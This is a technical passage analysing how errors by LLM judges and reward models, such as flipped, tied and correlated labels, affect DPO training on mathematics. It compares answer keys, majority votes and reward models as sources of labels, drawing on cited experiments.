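A judge's error rate also depends on which policy wrote the solutions. *Variation in Verification* reports that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, while a strong model's wrong solutions tend to be consistent throughout. If the judge accepted 95% of correct solutions and half of each model's solutions were correct, an accepted solution would have a 75% chance of being correct if Llama wrote it, but only 53% if Qwen3 did. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accept more incorrect solutions from models that reason as they do. A false-positive rate measured on one policy may therefore be far too low for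 another, or for the same policy after training has improved it.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, checked the prediction about hard problems in a study of repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and had human experts re-examine the accepted ones. The experts found that 28% of these were false positives when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four and 49% when it took five to eight. The formula for $a$ predicts this rise with difficulty. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B re-examined the solutions, it found only 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4%, so checking one judge with another can badly understate the problem. The human figures aren't directly comparable with the error rates in Libra Bench, because Rao and colleagues were also concerned with lucky guesses, which reach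 the right answer through flawed reasoning.

### How many pairs a judge produces

With four solutions per problem matched one to one, the number of pairs is the number of accepted or of rejected solutions, whichever is smaller. If the judge accepts each solution with probability $q$, the average number of pairs per problem is

$$4q(1-q)\,\big[1+q(1-q)\big]$$

A judge that accepts half of the solutions yields 1.25 pairs per problem on average. One that accepts 90% yields 0.39, because it usually accepts all four solutions to a problem, which leaves no rejected solution to form a pair.

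When half of the solutions are correct, Libra-MATH would produce 1.22 pairs per problem, against 1.09 for the more lenient R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Multiplying these by the shares of correctly ordered pairs in the first table gives 0.83 and 0.63 such pairs per problem. Libra-MATH is eight points more accurate and would therefore produce about 31% more correctly ordered pairs. These figures assume that half of the solutions to every problem are correct, so the true difference in Zhou and colleagues' training data could be larger or smaller.

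A judge can produce more pairs because it makes more errors. On the hard problem, with $p=0.1$, a perfect judge would produce only 0.39 pairs, since the policy often writes no correct solution. Libra-MATH would produce 1.05, of which 0.29 are in the right order. On a problem that the policy never solves, gold labels would give no pairs, but Libra-MATH's false positives would still create 0.90, all pairing two incorrect solutions.

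Problems that a model rarely solves can be common. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a Llama model whose attempts at 128 competition problems were correct 27% of the time on average. The model almost never solved 44 of those problems. A developer could drop the problems on which a judge accepts only one solution in four, but would also lose many of the rare correct solutions.

The pairing rule also changes these numbers. *V-STaR* (2024), which used DPO to train a judge, drew pairs from all combinations of correct and incorrect solutions. If the judge accepts one solution out of four, this rule can give three pairs, while one-to-one matching gives one. Each pair is as likely to be right as under one-to-one matching, but all three share a chosen solution, so a single false positive makes all three wrong.

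Drawing more solutions per problem produces more pairs but does not make their labels more accurate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that, when choosing an answer to submit, resampling cannot raise accuracy beyond a fixed limit because it does not reduce the checker's chance of a false positive. Extra sampling can make training data worse, because the additional pairs come mostly from harder problems. When Rao and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16, the number of pairs for a Llama policy rose from 5,246 to 16,241, but the trained policy's average on five mathematics tests went from 21.7% to 20.7%. The drop is small, and harder problems differ in more than the accuracy of their labels, but tripling the number of pairs did not improve the average.

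### When errors are not independent

The formulas describe one problem at a time, so putting the average $p$ of a whole training set into them gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of the problems are hard, with $p=0.1$, half are easy, with $p=0.9$, and Libra-MATH's $t$ and $f$ stay the same. Overall, 50% of the solutions are correct, as in Libra Bench. Using this average gives 68% of pairs in the right order, but only 33% would be, and about 66% would be ties. The figures for balanced problems are close to the best case, and results could be much worse on a real training set with many very hard and very easy problems.

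A judge's errors may be correlated even within one problem. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, on problems where half of the solutions are correct. If its errors are independent, 81% of pairs are in the right order, 1% are flipped and 18% are tied. If it instead judges every solution correctly on 90% of problems and every solution wrongly on the other 10%, its accuracy, $t$, $f$ and the expected number of pairs stay the same. But 90% of pairs are now in the right order, 10% are flipped and none are tied. The shared errors have turned ties into both correctly ordered and flipped pairs, making flips ten times as common.

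Judges often solve the problem themselves and then compare answers, so a judge's own mistake can lead it to accept a wrong solution and reject correct ones. In the example of James's letters, a judge that leaves out the second friend gets 312 pages instead of 624. It then accepts solution C, which has the same mistake, and rejects A and B, which are correct, and D, which is wrong in a different way. The one resulting pair has C as the chosen response, and it is flipped if the rejected response is A or B.

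*Variation in Verification* offers some evidence that judges fail this way. Of the examined cases in which GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, 39.1% contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own working. On some difficult logic questions with three or four options, judges did worse than chance. A judge that always picks the same wrong option rejects every correct response and accepts the incorrect ones that give that option, so none of its pairs can rank a correct response above an incorrect one.

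Asking the judge to solve the problem first can still be worthwhile. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on incorrect solutions was 56.1% with a prompt from an earlier reward model and 68.0% with a prompt that included this instruction, while its accuracy on correct solutions hardly changed. The judge also solves the problem again for each solution, so it may make a mistake on one and not on the next. The correlation between its errors depends on how often it repeats the same mistake.

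In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how correlated errors are for simple programs that compare final answers with a key. Across nearly 25,000 groups of eight solutions to the same problem, the correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, where zero would mean independence. By a standard conversion, eight verdicts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin did not separate out. A thinking judge's correlation could be higher or lower, because it fails for different reasons from a program that can't parse a fraction.

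Using several judges may not help much if they all accept the same wrong solutions. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote accepts these answers every time, while a single judge sometimes rejects them. The vote also accepts correct solutions that a few judges would have rejected, so it raises precision only if it increases the acceptance rate for correct solutions by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. In Iyengar's data, voting lowered the precision attainable with many samples on MATH-500 but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

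### Pairing the highest score with the lowest

Pairing by score needs no threshold, but it produces a pair even when all the solutions are correct or all are incorrect. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, four samples contain no correct solution 66% of the time, and then both solutions in the pair are incorrect however good the reward model is. With 16 samples, this happens 19% of the time.

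More samples therefore make it more likely that at least one solution is correct, but the reward model still has to rank a correct solution first. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, the chance that the top-scoring solution is correct approaches the precision at the very top of the score range. This can be higher or lower than $a$, the average precision of accepted solutions in the earlier formula. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 solutions are correct. If the reward model gives its top score to 50 of these and to 45 incorrect solutions, 53% of the top-scoring solutions are correct, nearly twice Libra-MATH's 28% on the hard problem. If only 10 correct solutions get the top score along with the same 45 incorrect ones, the figure is 18%. In that case, the top-scoring solutions that a larger sample adds are mostly incorrect.

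*West-of-N* (2024), which uses best-and-worst pairs to train reward models, includes a more encouraging theorem. If a preference model's estimated probability that one response beats another is never off by more than some amount, then with unlimited samples the best-and-worst pair is in the right order with a probability of at least one minus twice that amount. For example, a maximum error of 5 percentage points would guarantee a probability of at least 90%. But the guarantee depends on the largest error, which average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure, and choosing the most extreme of many responses tends to pick out those with large errors.

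The practical evidence comes from chat. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained four policies on these pairs by DPO. Taking more samples did not steadily improve the results and often made them worse. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score generally worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. For one Llama policy, this raised the win rate by about three points, to 48.2%. The most extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to them. Wrong labels may not be the reason, since the lowest-scoring chat response is probably bad in most cases.

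## What wrong pairs do to training

When GPT-4.1 labels solutions to problems that the policy solves half the time, only 48% of the pairs rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. If the errors are random, DPO should still move the policy in the right direction, because flipped pairs are much rarer than correctly ordered ones, and pairs with two correct or two incorrect solutions cancel out on average. Experiments on summarisation and chat mostly support this. But in what seems to be the only controlled test on mathematics, flipping a fifth of the labels left the policy worse than before training.

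### The first update

For one pair, a small training step on the DPO loss moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. The step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ starts at one half for every pair.

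For one prompt, let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's correct responses and $g_-$ the average over its incorrect ones. As before, $a$ is the chance that an accepted response is correct, and $b$ is the chance that a rejected response is incorrect. If the judge's errors depend only on correctness, the correct responses that it accepts are typical of all the correct ones, and the incorrect responses that it accepts are typical of all the incorrect ones. The same holds for the responses it rejects. The average difference between the chosen and the rejected gradient is then

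$$\big[a\,g_++(1-a)\,g_-\big]-\big[(1-b)\,g_++b\,g_-\big]=(a+b-1)\,(g_+-g_-)$$

With perfect labels, the factor $a+b-1$ equals 1. Random errors make it smaller, so the average step is shorter but points the same way. The factor also equals the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of flipped pairs, since ties contribute nothing on average. When half of the solutions are correct, the factor is 0.65 for Libra-MATH, 0.53 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.38 for GPT-4.1.

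The average step points the wrong way only if $a+b$ is below 1. Writing $q$ for the share of all solutions that the judge accepts,

$$a+b-1=\frac{p(1-p)\,(t-f)}{q(1-q)}$$

so the sign depends only on whether the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Difficulty doesn't affect the sign. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, Libra-MATH's factor drops to 0.26 but stays positive, even though most of its pairs contain two incorrect solutions.

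This partly rescues benchmark accuracy as a measure. Multiplying the factor by the number of pairs that a judge produces from four solutions gives the total push per problem:

$$4p(1-p)\,(t-f)\,\big[1+q(1-q)\big]$$

The last bracket always lies between 1 and 1.25, so the total for a given problem depends almost entirely on $t-f$. On a benchmark where half of the solutions are correct, $t-f$ is twice the accuracy minus one. If half of the policy's solutions are correct, Libra-MATH's labels supply about 63% of the push that gold labels would, and GPT-4.1's supply about 38%. Some judges mislabel a larger share of pairs on hard problems, but they also produce more pairs, which partly offsets the errors.

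Even errors that a judge repeats across all solutions to a problem leave the average unchanged. In the earlier example of a judge that judges 90% of solutions correctly, shared errors raise the share of flipped pairs from 1% to 10%, but they also raise the share of correctly ordered pairs from 81% to 90%, so the difference between the two stays at 80%. However, the shared errors are concentrated in a tenth of the problems, where every pair pushes the policy the wrong way.

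The average leaves out the noise, though. A tied pair still moves the policy towards one incorrect solution and away from another, and these moves cancel only over many pairs. If the random part of each pair's effect on the policy stays about the same size, a training set needs roughly $1/(a+b-1)^2$ times as many pairs to give an equally clear signal, which is 2.4 times as many for Libra-MATH and 6.8 times for GPT-4.1.

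### Where training would settle

The weights change as the policy learns. Suppose it has learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones with a margin of 1. A rightly ordered pair now has a weight of 0.27. A flipped pair has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73, so it pulls 2.7 times as hard. Flipped pairs therefore gain influence as the policy improves, until they balance the others. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ and a margin of $m$, this happens when

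$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon\,\sigma(m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This margin is also called the implicit reward gap, because DPO treats $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the general version, which also covers pairs where the true preference is uncertain. The best gap is the log-odds that the label favours the first response. *ROPO* (2024) expresses the same shift as a change in probability. If the first response has a true probability $P$ of being better, flips move the policy's estimate towards one half by $2\varepsilon\,|P-\tfrac12|$. When $P=1$, the estimate falls from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$.

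Among pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, Libra-MATH's flip rate of 4.1% gives a best gap of 3.2, and GPT-4.1's rate of 16.5% gives a best gap of 1.6. For any flip rate above zero and below one half, the best gap is finite and favours the correct response. With perfect labels there would be no finite optimum, and the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.

A gap of 1.6 is half of 3.2 but still very large in practice. With $\beta=0.1$, it means that the log-probability of the correct response has risen by 16 relative to the incorrect one, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about nine million. A policy that reached this optimum would hardly ever give the incorrect response, whichever judge supplied the labels. So if random flips do serious damage, it must be because real training doesn't reach the optimum or doesn't have enough data to find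 it.

Zhou and colleagues' policies probably stopped well short of the optimum. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, reaching it would take a relative change in log-probability of 160 for GPT-4.1's labels and 316 for Libra-MATH's, and their learning rate was only $10^{-6}$. The size and noisiness of the early training steps are therefore probably a better guide to their results than the optimum is.

### Memorising single labels

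The calculation of the optimum assumes that the policy treats similar pairs alike, so their labels average out. But each pair normally gets only one label, and the loss treats that label as certain. Like a correctly labelled pair, a flipped pair has no finite optimum when taken alone, because its loss keeps falling as the policy favours the incorrect solution more strongly.

A network with billions of parameters can use an odd phrase or a particular number to identify one flipped pair, and fit its label without changing how it ranks other pairs. That alone would limit the harm to one problem, but raising the probability of an incorrect solution can also strengthen the reasoning that produced it. Extra epochs make this more likely, because correctly ordered pairs lose weight once the policy has learned them, while flipped pairs keep a high weight until the policy has fitted them too.

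It is unclear how much DPO memorises in practice. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, warn that deep networks are "prone to overfit to noise patterns in the training data", but their results are not clear evidence of memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a standard remedy for memorisation, but more dropout made their policies considerably worse. A larger $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to the reference model, didn't help either and sometimes hurt.

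Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, found further evidence that reversed pairs mainly weaken the training signal. They trained a small model on film reviews for one epoch with 0%, 10% or 30% of the pairs reversed. The more pairs they reversed, the more slowly the policy moved away from the reference model. Slower movement is expected if right and wrong pairs cancel out, whereas memorising many contradictory labels should require large changes to the policy. But one epoch gives little time to memorise anything, and film reviews are much shorter than a modern reasoning model's solutions.

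### Flipping labels in summarisation and chat

Gao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how DPO responds to noise. Their policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A separate 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled the true order of each pair. Gao and colleagues then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels. After training, the same reward model compared the policy's responses with those of the untrained policy. They repeated each run five to ten times with different random seeds.

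As the share of wrong labels rose, the win rate fell slowly at first and then faster. Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still beat the untrained one more than half of the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost slightly more often than it won.

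The experiments used three kinds of noise: flipping labels at random, flipping close pairs more often than clear ones, and adding random errors to the reward scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same damage. None of them consistently favoured a particular kind of response, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of a judge with a systematic bias.

Wu and colleagues also flipped labels in a chat dataset, Anthropic's HH, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on it. The trained policy's implicit reward ranked unseen pairs the same way as the dataset 63.6% of the time with no added flips, 61.3% with 20% flipped and 55.2% with 40% flipped. Guessing would score 50%, so at 40% the policy had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, judged by GPT-4, fell from 54.4% to 49.0%.

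The true noise rates in that experiment were higher than the nominal ones. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in this dataset are already wrong. If a quarter are wrong, randomly flipping 40% of all labels brings the total to 45%, within the range where Gao and colleagues saw steep losses.

Im and Li offer a theory of why the losses accelerate. They analyse short training runs instead of the final optimum, and assume that the policy represents the two kinds of example as two clusters. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate approaches one half. The number of pairs needed to withstand a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic terms, where $1-2\varepsilon$ is the factor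 $a+b-1$ for a dataset without ties. Compared with clean data, a flip rate of 10% would require about 1.6 times as many pairs, 30% about 6 times as many, and 40% about 25 times as many. A fixed dataset may therefore be large enough at flip rates of 10% and 30% but much too small at 40%.

The experiments used Llama models and statements that a person with a certain attitude would or wouldn't agree with. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that never communicate), but only 5.1 apart for desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on acausal trades held steady until much higher flip rates, while accuracy on safety precautions soon began to fall almost linearly. The results are averages over ten runs and hold for DPO and two related losses.

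Robustness also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama separated the statements most widely and tolerated the most noise, while a smaller Llama did worst on both. This suggests that flipped labels may do more damage in hard mathematics than in chat, because a long solution with one subtle mistake can look almost identical to a correct one. A policy that can't distinguish the two internally has no general rule to override a wrong label.

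On some tasks, wrong pairs do little harm to DPO training. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) includes a planning task on which DPO policies competed against the larger model PaLM 2-L. The win rate was 47.7% before DPO, 83.0% after DPO with 10% of the labels flipped, and 79.6% with 30% flipped. Tripling the flip rate therefore reduced the gain by only about a tenth.

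### Flipping labels in mathematics

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, report much greater damage on GSM8K. They sampled four solutions per problem, had a language model rank them, and paired the top-ranked solution with one that the starting policy found almost equally likely. They then randomly flipped up to 30% of the pairs. The table compares their results for ordinary DPO with those from chat and planning.

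| Pairs flipped (%) | Chat, unseen pairs ranked correctly (%), Wu and colleagues | Planning, win rate (%), *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | GSM8K score (%), Abas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.6 | not reported | 58.7 |
| 10 | 62.3 | 83.0 | 56.2 |
| 20 | 61.3 | 81.5 | 47.6 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 79.6 | 42.1 |
| 40 | 55.2 | not reported | not reported |

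Abas and colleagues call the GSM8K figures win rates, but the score without flips, 58.7%, matches the share of exactly correct answers they report elsewhere, so the other figures are presumably shares of correct answers too. The policy scored 52.3% before DPO. Flipping 10% of the pairs removed some of the benefit of training, and flipping 20% left the policy nearly five points below its score before DPO.

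The score with 20% flips is well below what the first-step calculation predicts. Flipping 20% of the pairs cuts the average push to 60% of its original size. If the improvement shrank in proportion, the policy would have gained about 3.8 points and reached 56.1%. At 10% flips, the same reasoning predicts 57.4%, close to the observed 56.2%. The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of at most 1.4 points, and sampling error in the test is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall at 20%.

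Some labels were probably already wrong before the flipping began, which would explain part of the result. If the ranking model had put 15% of the pairs in the wrong order, another 20% of random flips would raise the total to 29%. The average push would still be positive, so these errors can't explain a loss by themselves. The choice of rejected solutions may matter more. Pairing solutions that the policy finds about equally likely puts many near-misses into the data, and these may be the pairs whose labels a policy can only memorise. The result comes from one appendix table without error bars and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

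Two less controlled experiments also suggest that bad pairs can make models worse at mathematics. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) compares ways of choosing pairs for three models with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO on randomly chosen pairs raised GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points. On MATH, which is harder and more varied, it slightly helped one model but lowered the scores of the other two by about a point. The paper attributes the drops to noisy pairs, but it didn't vary the noise rate, and changes of a point can easily occur by chance.

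Rao and colleagues corrupted the answer key instead of the pairs. They replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and ran repeated rounds of DPO. A false key has no effect unless the policy produces a solution ending in 0, which then becomes the chosen one. These errors always reward the same wrong answer, unlike random flips. With only two attempts per problem, this happened for 4.3% of samples, but the sampling also found too few usable pairs, and the policy stalled at 12.7% accuracy. With heavy sampling, it happened for 28.1% of samples. Rao and colleagues report that the correct pairs limited the damage at first, but that the policy later deteriorated.

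Nobody seems to have flipped a known share of gold labels on a reasoning model's own long solutions. An experiment that does this should also replace a known share of the pairs with ties, which judges produce far more often than flips.

### What two incorrect solutions can teach

Two incorrect solutions are rarely equally bad, and a judge may have had some reason to accept one and reject the other. Such a tied pair may therefore add more than noise, which is all it would add if errors were random.

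In the example of James's letters, suppose a judge accepts solution C, which forgets the second friend, and rejects D, which multiplies the weekly total by 12. Training then pushes the policy towards correctly using 52 weeks in a year, but also towards forgetting the friend. If a judge's false positives tend to be solutions with fewer or smaller mistakes, the useful lessons could outweigh the harmful ones across many pairs.

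In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models on pairs in which both answers were wrong. Across seven language models and eight datasets, the models could tell less wrong answers from more wrong ones up to 20.9% better than by guessing. Training on these wrong-over-wrong preferences made their answers less wrong and sometimes correct.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, went further and argued that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Their cleanest experiment uses a trivial skill, writing section headings in bold. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 such headings per response before training. They then trained it on pairs in which both responses had fewer headings than that:

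| Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings per response after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

The pairs with no difference barely changed the policy, as the first-step formula predicts for ties. When the pairs differed by one heading, always in the same direction, the policy learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses with three headings instead reduced the number of headings to 4.4, because it only imitates the examples.

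Geng and colleagues also tested this on general ability. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, without checking which response was right. Seven of eight benchmark scores rose, including MATH from 43.0% to 43.5% and GSM8K from 83.7% to 84.2%. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered MATH to 42.3% and GSM8K to 83.4%. The individual changes are too small to trust, but the overall pattern is what a weak, consistent signal should produce.

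The signal was weak, since the sibling scored 39.6% on MATH, only 3.4 points below the larger model. If both models did as well on the training problems as on MATH, correctly ordered pairs would outnumber flipped ones by 3.4% of the total, giving a factor of about 0.03. GPT-4.1's factor on balanced problems is more than ten times as large. In a bigger experiment, Geng and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with those from an even smaller one. Its average over 11 benchmarks matched that of a policy trained on responses from much stronger models, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred response in each pair.

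So Libra-MATH's pairs of two incorrect solutions aren't necessarily wasted, and $a+b-1$ may understate the value of its labels. The value of these pairs depends on whether the judge accepts the better incorrect solution more often than the worse one. Accuracy benchmarks can't measure this, because they count every false positive as equally bad. The headings experiment also points to a risk that a judge with a slight but consistent preference for an irrelevant feature could teach the policy that feature very effectively, through pairs of two correct solutions as well as pairs of two incorrect ones.

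### When the chosen solution becomes less likely

DPO can damage reasoning even if every label is right. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect actions in mathematics, programming and logic, using reference solutions to check them. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on these and 340,000 general chat pairs lowered its average over 12 tests from 46.5% to 44.5%. Its MATH score fell from 32.6% to 28.3%, and its score on LeetCode programming problems fell from 20.0% to 8.3%.

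The other two methods, KTO and NCA, raised the average to 48.8% and 48.1%. Unlike DPO, both train the policy to make good responses more likely in absolute terms. During DPO training, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, but the loss still went down because those of the rejected responses fell faster. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the rewards fell without limit and training failed.

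Suppose the chosen response's probability falls from 10% to 5%, while the rejected one's falls from 10% to 1%. The margin between them has grown, which lowers the loss, but together they have lost 14 percentage points of probability to other responses, which the pair contains no information about. Yuan and colleagues argue that this matters more in reasoning, where most possible answers are wrong, than in chat, where many are acceptable.

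They also note that the three methods came in the same order by the final rewards of their chosen responses as by their test results. With only three methods, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. Pang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for the explanation, because plain DPO did much worse than their version with an added term for the probability of the chosen solution.

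But plain DPO doesn't always hurt. Lanchantin and colleagues saw gains from it with an answer key. One difference is that their policy wrote its own solutions, whereas Yuan and colleagues took most of theirs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and stronger models. A policy can also become less likely to write one sampled solution without becoming less likely to answer correctly, because the lost probability may go to other correct ways of writing the same argument.

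If training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, ties (pairs in which both solutions are correct or both are incorrect) no longer cancel out. Training on two incorrect solutions would take probability away from wrong answers, which might even help, depending on where that probability went, but training on two correct solutions would take it away from right ones. GPT-4.1 produces many pairs of correct solutions, and so does Libra-MATH on easy problems. Leaving out problems on which the judge accepts nearly every solution would remove many of these pairs and do little harm, since the policy can already solve most of those problems.

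## Labels from answer keys and from majority votes

On school and competition problems that a policy already solves fairly often, it can learn almost as much from majority votes among its own solutions as from an answer key. A more accurate reward model has little to add on these problems. Majority votes give the wrong label when the policy's most common answer is wrong, so an accurate reward model could help most on those problems.

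### How far an answer key takes a policy

Pang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on gold-labelled pairs in repeated rounds, and each round improved accuracy by less than the one before. On GSM8K, the four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. On the harder MATH problems, three rounds raised accuracy from 12.5% to 17.7%, then 19.9%, then 20.8%.

The slowdown probably happened because each round used the same problems, and the policy made fewer mistakes to learn from as it improved. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because for many questions the policy no longer produced an incorrect solution. Wrong labels can't explain the slowdown, since a program compared every final answer with the key. New solutions helped more than extra pairs from the old ones. Doubling the number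 of pairs in the first round added only 1.7 points on GSM8K, much less than a second round did.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, saw a similar plateau with a newer policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on 8,000 MATH problems with an answer key. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 32.0% to 44.5% in three rounds and then stalled. After they raised the sampling temperature to make the solutions more varied, the policy reached 48.2% in the sixth round, compared with 46.2% at the original temperature.

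The DPO policy did about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning. Five models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point averaged between 43.7% and 48.7%, and another iterative DPO model averaged 47.0%. The comparison is rough, because one of the five tests has only 40 problems and the DPO policy's lead on it is three problems. The policy scored 74.8% on MATH-500, well below the 80.4% of the best reinforcement learning model. But its training took little compute, about a day on four GPUs.

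The choice of solutions can matter a great deal even when the labels are equally good. Lanchantin and colleagues used an answer key to label solutions for both online and offline DPO, and online DPO produced about twice the gain.

An answer key also guarantees only that the final answer is right. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the solution is then labelled correct even if its reasoning is wrong. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) tested the effect of this on GSM8K, using five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on selected solutions. Accuracy levelled off at around 86% whether solutions were selected by answer key or by majority vote. A third method, which also checked the individual steps, rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers and reached 91.0%. Adding DPO raised this only to 91.2%.

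A reward model that checks reasoning could in principle train a better policy than an answer key. Libra Bench would count many of that model's rejections as errors, because the benchmark checks only whether the final answer is right.

### Reward models that learned from the answers

Tu and colleagues also compared sources of labels directly, in a single round of DPO on MATH problems. They labelled solutions with an answer key, a reward model that scores whole solutions, or one that scores each step. When using a reward model, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

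| Source of labels | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Answer key | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Reward model, whole solutions | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Reward model, single steps | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |

The choice of policy mattered much more than the source of the labels. Qwen2.5-7B reached 63.2% with labels from DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, again about the same as with the answer key.

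These results are weaker evidence about reward models than they seem. Tu and colleagues used the reference answers to select the reward models' training data, which came from the same MATH problems that the reward models later labelled. A reward model would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

Tu and colleagues suggest that Llama gained so little because it rarely checks or corrects its own work. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lanchantin and colleagues got clear gains from an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

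Like Abas and colleagues, they also ran a controlled test of label noise in mathematics, reversing preference pairs at random. Qwen2.5-7B's training remained fairly stable with up to 30% of pairs reversed, but its accuracy dropped sharply at higher shares. That looks milder than the result of Abas and colleagues, whose policy ended up worse than before training when they flipped 20%.

### Replacing the key with a vote

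Correct solutions all give the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to give different answers. In the example of James's letters, solutions A and B both give 624 pages, C gives 312 and D gives 144. The most common answer is 624, so it wins the vote without anyone having to judge a solution.

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes to train the policy. The policy generates eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. The method drops a problem if its top answer gets less than half of the votes, and this threshold rises in the second round. The policy also generates new problems, which need no answer key because the vote supplies the answers.

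Prasad and colleagues take Pang and colleagues' version of the DPO loss and multiply it by the vote margin,

$$w=\frac{\text{votes for the chosen answer}-\text{votes for the rejected answer}}{\text{number of solutions}}$$

so a pair with a seven-to-one vote gets a weight of 0.75, and a four-to-three vote gets 0.125. If the two answers have equal votes, the pair has no effect.

They compared the votes with an answer key and with ArmoRM, the number-output model that scored 59.3% on Libra Bench. The policies were two 8-billion-parameter Llama models without instruction tuning. The table gives accuracy after two rounds under greedy decoding, where the policy always writes the most probable next token.

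| Source of labels | GSM8K, Llama-3 (%) | MATH, Llama-3 (%) | GSM8K, Llama-3.1 (%) | MATH, Llama-3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 14.5 | 43.1 | 15.7 |
| ArmoRM | 50.1 | 18.1 | 60.0 | 20.7 |
| Majority vote | 63.9 | 19.7 | 64.2 | 23.2 |
| Answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| Answer key, plus votes on other problems | 66.6 | 20.5 | 68.5 | 24.4 |

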